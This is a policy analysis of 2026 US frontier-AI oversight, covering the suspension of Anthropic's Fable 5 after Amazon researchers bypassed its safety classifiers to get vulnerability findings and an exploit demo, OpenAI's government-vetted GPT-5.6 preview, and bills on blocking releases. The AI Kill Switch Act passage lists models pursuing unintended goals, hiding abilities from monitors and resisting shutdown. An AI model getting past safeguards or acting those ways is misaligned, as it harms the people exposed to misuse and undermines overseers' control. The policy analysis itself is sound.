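The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, that the government had described the technique to it only verbally, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

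How serious this was depends on what the safeguards were meant to stop. Fable 5's filters are smaller AI systems called classifiers, which Anthropic deliberately set to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless material. A "universal jailbreak", which opens up a whole class of dangerous abilities, would be far worse. Anthropic said that no tester had found one for Fable 5, and that Amazon's technique unlocked only material within the safety margin.

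Anthropic then tested other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had, and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Administration officials disagreed, saying that Amazon had raised its concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was later asked in Congress about a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler said the department had acted on its own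 evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre.

That account is less convincing because, according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why a narrow way around them justified taking the model away from everyone. The government might reasonably have wanted a few days to investigate after learning of the bypass, but the restrictions lasted much longer.

 

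Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", News Times reported. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked Commerce what criteria it would use to restore access, how long that would take and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he let approved organisations, including their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again, while the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but restoring it first was consistent with staged release because its users were known defenders. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

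Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more coding requests that were harmless. Spencer Fane lists three promises that Lutnick recorded: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls and did not state criteria for doing so or offer any appeal.

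The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale with four measures: how much more the technique lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure.

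### OpenAI's preview by request

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model gradually. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, citing The Information, reports that Lutnick then called Sam Altman to advise against even a staggered launch until other agencies had approved it. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer".

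*OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The Next Web (2026) described the preview as the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

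A source close to the talks told Axios that officials were worried about the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI had assessed the model as below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

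The company complied but objected to the process becoming the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. It described the preview as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. No official cited a law that required the preview, and the framework under the executive order did not yet exist. The framework's 30-day window would not have covered the preview anyway, because it closes when trusted partners get access.

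CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead (*Scoop*, 2026), and general release followed two days later. It is hard to judge what the extra 13 days achieved. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments.

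### The unpublished framework

A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete and had met its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers had read the government's secret AI review rules while open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the rules published. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's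 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents despite an earlier agreement with the nonprofit.

Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, and SecureBio does the same with some of its questions. De Mooy accepts this and considers pre-release review reasonable in principle. But she points out that export rules have long published their thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could likewise name the kinds of ability that trigger a review.

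De Mooy would also have them state when the time limit starts, what happens when it expires, how organisations qualify for early access and how a developer can appeal. She proposes that a release should go ahead by default once the time expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. About 100 organisations had early access by August, but the criteria for choosing them had not been published.

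### Stages that developers chose

Developers also kept restricting models on their own initiative. On 6 October Anthropic divided access to its models' cyber abilities into three tiers. Security professionals could apply for the tier that matched their work, and would get the company's most capable models with fewer blocked requests. This kind of stage has no end date, because access depends on what each person needs.

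Google DeepMind limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users that month. Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index of model abilities on 28 October, when most people still could not use it. As long as the federal framework is secret, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company chose a restriction like this entirely on its own.

Anthropic went further in November, when it paused the general release of all new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei announced the pause in the same essay as the delay to the company's next training run. In April Anthropic had withheld one model because of what that model could do, whereas the pause applies to models it has not yet finished. Because the pause depends on the filters and not on a date, the company has a reason to improve them quickly, but it also decides when they are good enough.

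### Had the voluntary scheme become licensing?

Critics began calling the scheme a licensing system almost as soon as Trump signed the order. On 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that events had proved them right. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case. It argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the president set the standards for new models, choose who got them early and decide when the public could have them.

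The administration rejects this. After reports that it had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the order's disclaimer and said all testing and meetings were voluntary. On this view, the action against Anthropic was a separate use of export law to address a particular risk.

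For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the critics are right in substance. Lutnick explicitly demanded a licence in his letter. The requirement came after release and formally covered only service to foreigners, but Anthropic could not serve anyone without the licence.

OpenAI's case is less clear, because the company could legally have refused, but it had just watched its main competitor lose two products in an evening. Kessler made the connection himself in July, when a congressman asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. Kessler is in charge of those penalties and presented them as the alternative to cooperating, so the government's requests are not really voluntary.

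Some critics also suspect that the action against Anthropic was political retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The administration also restricted OpenAI, which suggests that retaliation was not the whole explanation, though it made a request of OpenAI rather than giving it an order, as it did with Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, which distrusts the administration's motives, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

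The evidence for licensing is weaker after July. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after warning about it, and Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, so any federal review did not stop developers from releasing models quickly. But in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers, which suggests that it expected to routinely review new models first. No company has publicly tested whether a developer could decline that review and release its model anyway.

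## Who should be able to block a release?

In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 under a law written for exports, and it slowed the release of GPT-5.6 by asking the developer to do so. Congress has never explicitly given an agency the power to keep a dangerous model from the public, a power the European Commission has had since August. Developers, a think tank and members of Congress have published plans to fill this gap in US law. They agree that someone outside the developer should examine the most capable models, but they disagree about whether a bad result should stop the release.

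### Four plans for outside review

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on 2 June. Khan (2026) examines it provision by provision in a commentary of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

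OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise and no single gatekeeper. Khan accepts that it is legitimate not to want one government censor between a company and its customers. But she points out that the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and that neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo a biological attack. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late.

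Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Developers would test their own models and then hire at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review. Anthropic sets out several ways to enforce this. In the main one, a government agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not produced the required reports.
- Its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
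- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe that the safeguards did not remove.

The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Counting too little evaluation time as a violation is a good idea, because a developer that gave its evaluator four days would risk its own launch.

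In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes a simpler rule that would bar developers from releasing any model that fails a mandatory review. Either CAISI or licensed private auditors could do the review. Sexton would also require staged release by law, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting each model first.

The main bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organisation, for continuous assessment. An auditor that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill would not require anyone to judge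 a model safe before public release, an omission Sexton considers critical.

| | Anthropic's June framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Third Way's memo | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^25 operations, from developers with over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | The "most capable", with no stated line | Frontier models, defined by training and capability | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies |
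| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator | CAISI | CAISI or licensed auditors | The developer and, for the biggest companies, a licensed auditor |
| Who decides | An agency, perhaps only through a court | The developer | The reviewing body | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Standard of proof | A listed violation, such as a finding of significant catastrophic risk | None, because CAISI cannot block | Whether the model is "safe to release" | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
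| Time limit | Temporary orders could lapse unless a court upheld them | A deadline for CAISI, after which the developer may go ahead | Decisions must expire, but with no set period | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Appeal | Fast court review | None needed | Unspecified | A departmental hearing, then a federal court |
| State law | Override only with a federal law at least as strong | Override on the same risks | Unspecified | Override on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

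None of the four puts a number on how likely a catastrophe must be. The FRONTIER Act's standard sounds the strictest because it refers to "imminent" risk, but it may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. If a public model could help someone build a virus over the next year, the Secretary could argue that the risk was already present. A court might disagree, but developers would not know until one ruled.

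State laws would lose the most force under OpenAI's plan and the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill is meant to override. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The same sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). The override in July's FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

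The override also has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Developers, however, would have at least a year to publish the required safety frameworks, so California's duties could end months before the federal ones began. Khan warns of the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint. Congress could avoid it by starting the override on the day the federal duties take effect. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to matter elsewhere in the United States and abroad, and an early override would cut that work short.

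### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic described the power to block a model in three ways within six months. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had circulated in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

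In the draft, Anthropic chose the options for enforcement and licensing that gave the government less control, and it raised the standard from a significant risk to an imminent one. The draft did not flatly contradict the June framework, which had listed enforcement through the courts as one option and licensing as something to explore.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asked for much more on 30 November, when he outlined legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing.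 The government could block training and internal use as well as public release, under a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Covering models still inside the company is an important addition, because a power to block only releases does not address a model that is dangerous in the laboratory. Amodei also argued that voluntary good behaviour is not enough, since a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Still, legislators should judge Anthropic by the text it sends them, and the October draft, the only one of the three versions written as a law, gave the government the least power.

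### The bills in Congress

| Bill | Main power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model | Introduced in July 2026 and sent to House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | No release without complying with a federal evaluation programme | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
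| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Mandatory review | Blocked by one senator's objection on 29 September 2026 |
| Secure AI Development Act | Mandatory testing before release, with no power to block | Announced by Senator Mark Warner in July 2026 |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

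The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models that have already gone wrong. Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. This would help only with hosted models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such a model. The Next Web gives a second condition, at least $100 million of computing power for training. It reports that the government could step in if, among other events, a model pursued a goal its developers did not intend, hid an ability from its monitors, resisted shutdown, killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

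Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote the Risk Evaluation Act, dated 29 September 2025 in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that a year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote.

Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. The Senate never voted on the bill, so we can learn little from the episode about how much support it has.

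Semafor reported in September that Cruz was working on a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader, but its text was not public. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft under negotiation in the Senate that month. The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

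House leaders were less interested. On the day Cruz objected, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects them to try to regulate AI and President Trump to veto their bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so an AI law will probably not pass before 2029 unless many Republicans vote for it or Trump changes his mind. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

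### Which models would a compute line miss?

SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the Risk Evaluation Act set a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

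A large training project can still fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter in use for every token of text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and trains on 100 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^11 × 10^14, or 6 × 10^25 operations, 40% below the threshold.

So a 10^26 rule would not cover most of one leading developer's models in the year when such models first alarmed governments. The Commerce Department may have taken a model off the market in June that California does not count as a frontier model. The rule would also tend to miss small models that developers distil from larger ones, because they need much less training than the larger models did.

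SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes to an earlier model, and the FRONTIER Act copies this approach. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one project into stages, and Kaplan's figures put a model outside the law only if they count the same stages. But neither text clearly includes the computing used to train a separate teacher model or generate artificial training data, even if much of the new model's ability comes from them.

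Even a company that SB 53 covers can release models below the law's training-compute threshold without a report.

The problem will get worse as training becomes more efficient. If developers got three times as much out of each operation every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, just above Anthropic's proposed line, and the compute required would fall below that line in the third year. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must consider efficiency gains when they review its thresholds, but they can only raise the compute line, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

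Testing what a model can do would avoid this problem. The law firm King & Spalding reports that Warner's Secure AI Development Act defines a frontier model by its capabilities and has no fixed compute threshold. The Trump administration's voluntary scheme also uses capabilities, but only for hacking. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires it to be tested, and a developer that wants to avoid a full review has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities.

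Regulating the company is more predictable. Officials can read a company's accounts before it trains anything, and a rule based on those accounts can cover every model it builds, including those it never releases. Rep. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act's spending tests spare smaller innovators unnecessary paperwork. But a small company could fine-tune a downloaded model into something dangerous without meeting the spending test.

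Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending need a licensed auditor. A start-up that had spent $20 billion but had no revenue would meet neither test, however capable its model. Under Anthropic's version, either revenue or spending is enough, so the start-up would be covered.

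The best rule would probably combine these methods. It could use a company's spending to determine whether the company must run quick capability tests on all its models, and use the results to determine which models need a full review. Compute would still be useful for identifying a company that nobody had noticed.

### How far do aircraft and medicines help?

Supporters of a release veto often say that AI should face the same scrutiny as other dangerous products. In June, Amodei compared frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Sexton adds nuclear energy to the list.

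Aircraft regulators have something definite to measure. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. The manufacturer must show that everyone aboard a full airliner can evacuate in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. A system failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours.

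Drug trials are a closer match for staged release, because companies give a fixed compound to a few people, then to more, and compare the results with those of people who did not take it. Regulators still have to weigh benefits against side effects, but they have trial data on both.

Nobody has an equivalent count for a model that might escape control. Khan points out that loss of control and self-improvement have no accepted measures, and that even cyber and weapons abilities lack agreed methods of evaluation. This is partly because attackers adapt to a model's defences and share what works, whereas storms don't adapt to aircraft. A trial also cannot reproduce the harm. Patients in a drug trial mostly risk their own health, but the victims of a biological attack would be strangers.

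Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is close to how regulators judge a drug. A hypothetical model would bring $100 billion in benefits but might help cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If the chance of the pandemic is 0.5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes, but at 2% the expected loss is $200 billion and it fails. Two competent auditors could easily differ by that much, and they would have no test today to determine which of them was right.

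Speed is another difference. Sexton, who favours mandatory review, warns that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. One of his examples is a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. A developer may replace a model before such a review has properly begun.

The comparison supports letting someone outside the company block a release and making the company produce the evidence, but it doesn't establish how safe a model must be to pass. A sensible law would require numbers where tests exist, such as how often filters fail against skilled attackers, and otherwise a written argument that others could challenge. It would also leave room for better tests. For that reason, King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the FRONTIER Act, which licenses auditors to judge each company's safety framework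 and does not fix technical standards in law.

### Free speech and legal authority

A developer could challenge a ban on release as a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before anyone hears it. American courts rarely allow such orders. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code could be protected speech and that the export licensing rules for it were a prior restraint. The court later withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case.

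The government could reply that it was regulating what a model does, and that software that breaks into networks is more like a tool than a pamphlet. This is a good argument for regulating a hosted agent, but it is weaker for published weights and weaker still for a paper explaining how to train them. Nobody can be sure how the Supreme Court would distinguish these cases.

Procedure might decide the case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court set conditions for film licensing. A censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove the case there, and could hold the film back only briefly in the meantime. Anthropic's leaked bill fits that pattern best, because the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. That requirement would also slow the government down in an emergency.

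The FRONTIER Act is more exposed. The Secretary would have to justify an order at a departmental hearing, but the developer would have to sue to challenge it in court. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the developer claimed that the power itself was unconstitutional.

An agency that blocks releases could also be challenged for lacking the authority to do so. The Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. An agency that stretched an old export rule into a general system of release permits could lose on either ground. Congress could solve this problem by passing a statute that clearly authorizes the permits, but the free-speech objection would remain.

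### Political abuse of a veto

Sexton argues that the Fable 5 order at least looked political. He asks whether officials would have issued the same order for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, after a call about a flaw in its safeguards. Five Democratic senators have also complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). People who distrust this administration, or the next one, have good reason to hesitate before giving the government a stronger power.

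Sexton answers that the White House already has a veto in practice, so the choice is between a veto with rules and one without. This is persuasive about the present, but a statute would outlast one president's habits, and a badly written law could make abuse of the veto easier to defend in court.

The FRONTIER Act would give the decision to the cabinet secretary whose office issued the Fable 5 letter. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would also appoint that official and could ignore the advice. Anthropic's framework would limit the agency more tightly. The agency could act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. The drawback is that officials with classified evidence of a danger could not act if the developer and its evaluator had both missed it.

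An official can also abuse a veto by letting a favored company release a dangerous model. That company would be unlikely to sue, so published reviews would help more than courts. Outsiders could compare the evidence on two models and ask why only one was released.

### Who writes the tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the main companies regulated by the laws they have proposed. Their proposals may still be sincere, and few people outside the companies know enough to write good technical rules. Khan worries more about the tests than about the statute. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with frontier developers, using measurements the developers supply. Whoever defines a benchmark for self-improving AI largely decides what counts as dangerous, and can keep doing so long after Congress has stopped paying attention. Khan would let companies contribute, but would have a public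 body publish the methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say.

Auditors could have a similar problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, each auditor proposes its own benchmarks and methods for the Under Secretary to approve. Sexton warns that auditors who depend on laboratories for their fees could become rubber stamps. To prevent this, the bill requires officials to revoke an auditor's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. But the bill also protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That protection may persuade qualified organisations to take the work, though it removes one reason to do it carefully.

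Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, rating them on the rigour of their reasoning, and assigning the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment is especially useful because it stops a company from choosing a lenient reviewer.

Khan also asks whether private auditors are necessary. There are about five frontier developers, few enough for government staff to assess directly. CAISI could not do this with its present budget of $15 million. Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year, the figure in the Great American AI Act draft. Even then, CAISI might not be able to match the salaries that companies pay, and it would need conflict-of-interest rules for staff hired from those companies.

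### What would have changed for Fable 5?

The June dispute shows what the FRONTIER Act's safeguards would change. Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave Anthropic little warning, no explanation and no end date. Under the bill, he would have had to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. His order would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and reach Congress within three days. In June, members of Congress had to write and ask for much of this information.

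Anthropic could then have argued that a narrow way around Fable 5's filters fell far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe, which uses the same casualty and damage figures as California's. The definition covers only help with a weapon that is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could also have pointed out that other public models found the same software flaws.

Judicial review would have done little, because the real controls lasted 18 days. Under the bill, a provisional order can last 45 days, and a court normally has to wait for the final order. The departmental hearing could also have come too late, since the Secretary has 30 days from the developer's request to decide. The fastest remedy is a request to lift the order, which the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Courts would matter more in a longer dispute, where officials might also be more careful about issuing an order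 they could have to defend.

Deadlines would have made a larger difference, because an order under the bill lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding. This deadline is safer than OpenAI's deadline on testing. Officials have already had time to make their case when an order expires, but if CAISI runs out of time, the public may get a model that nobody has finished examining.

The bill is weakest on published criteria. If the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the emergency powers do not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who wanted more freedom could keep them secret. Congress could fix this by requiring officials to publish the criteria but not the tests, as De Mooy recommends for the current voluntary scheme.

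The bill has a larger gap if Fable 5 used fewer than 10^26 operations, because it would then not count as a frontier model. The bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could not use that procedure against Fable 5, and Anthropic could not claim its protections. Officials could use export law again, which would put Anthropic in the same position as on 12 June.

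## How much safety does a delay before public release buy?

The power to hold back a model is useful only if somebody uses the extra time to make the release safer. To defend against cyberattacks, the people who maintain important software can get the model first and use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own code before attackers have anything as good. This defender's head start was one of Anthropic's reasons for giving Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations first.

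### Why defenders need to go first

Defenders have more to do than attackers. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) list the steps on each side in *The Oracle's Gambit*. An attacker finds a flaw, writes code that exploits it, and attacks. A software company has to find the same flaw, write a fix (a patch), test that the patch breaks nothing else, release it, and wait for customers to install it. If both sides get a better model on the same day, both work faster, but the attacker still tends to finish first.

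Landolt and colleagues modeled release timing as a game in which a laboratory decides when each side gets its new model, and a defender and an attacker then race over a set of flaws. The defender does better when its model is more capable than the attacker's. Early access gives the defender that advantage, while a release to everyone or an embargo leaves both sides with the same model. The researchers asked a panel of language models to estimate how much successive AI models help with each step, and early access was the best option across the whole range of estimates. I would trust the direction of this effect, but I would not use the result to decide how many weeks a real delay should last, because estimates by language models are weak evidence of how fast people find and repair flaws.

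The software industry has long relied on a similar head start. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells only the vendor, and gives it about 90 days to prepare a patch before publishing the details. This works as long as nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, which is much less likely once anyone can use a model to find it.

### A bank, an attacker and a window

Early access does not guarantee that defenders will use the time well. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models this problem with a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. Policymakers choose the length of the defensive window, during which only the bank has the AI model, and the bank's liability, meaning how much of the harm from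 a breach it has to pay for.

A bank that pays for little of the damage has little reason to fix flaws quickly, but Gans finds that full liability can be worse than partial liability. An attacker who expects fast repairs will search faster, before the flaws disappear, and the bank's additional spending on defence can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer delay before public release weakens this objection, because the bank can respond to strong incentives while the attacker still has no access. In Gans's main case, full liability is best if the delay is long enough.

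Waiting also has a price, because everyone else goes without the model. When Gans chooses the window and the liability together, the best policy is one of three:

- Withholding makes sense when the expected harm outweighs the value of wider access even after the bank has had time to prepare.
- Staged access makes sense when the bank can remove enough risk during the window to justify the wait.
- Immediate release makes sense when wider access is worth more than the harm a delay would prevent.

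The more valuable wide access is, the shorter the window and the weaker the liability can be. Gans also finds that better search tools that help both sides equally make staged access the best choice in more situations. The window need not be longer, though, presumably because the bank can also search its own code faster.

His results apply to a bank whose initial exposure is small, so they may not carry over to an organisation with decades of neglected software. Liability is also of little use with the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source code, because they don't have a bank's budget and making them pay for breaches would mostly lead them to stop maintaining it.

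### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a program has 100 serious flaws that a new model can find. Trusted users have the model to themselves for 10 weeks, and each week they find 10 flaws and repair 6. By the end, they have found all 100 and repaired 60.

Attackers then get the model and have a 2% chance of finding and exploiting each flaw that is still open. If *n* flaws are open, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.98^*n*. That is 87% for 100 flaws and 55% for 40.

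| Scenario | Repaired before attackers catch up | Still open | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No window | 0 | 100 | 87% |
| 10 weeks, 6 repairs a week | 60 | 40 | 55% |
| 10 weeks, 2 repairs a week | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| 6 repairs a week, but attackers get a rival model after 5 weeks | 30 | 70 | 76% |
| 2 repairs a week, and attackers get a rival model after 5 weeks | 10 | 90 | 84% |
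| 16 weeks, 6 repairs a week | 96 | 4 | 8% |

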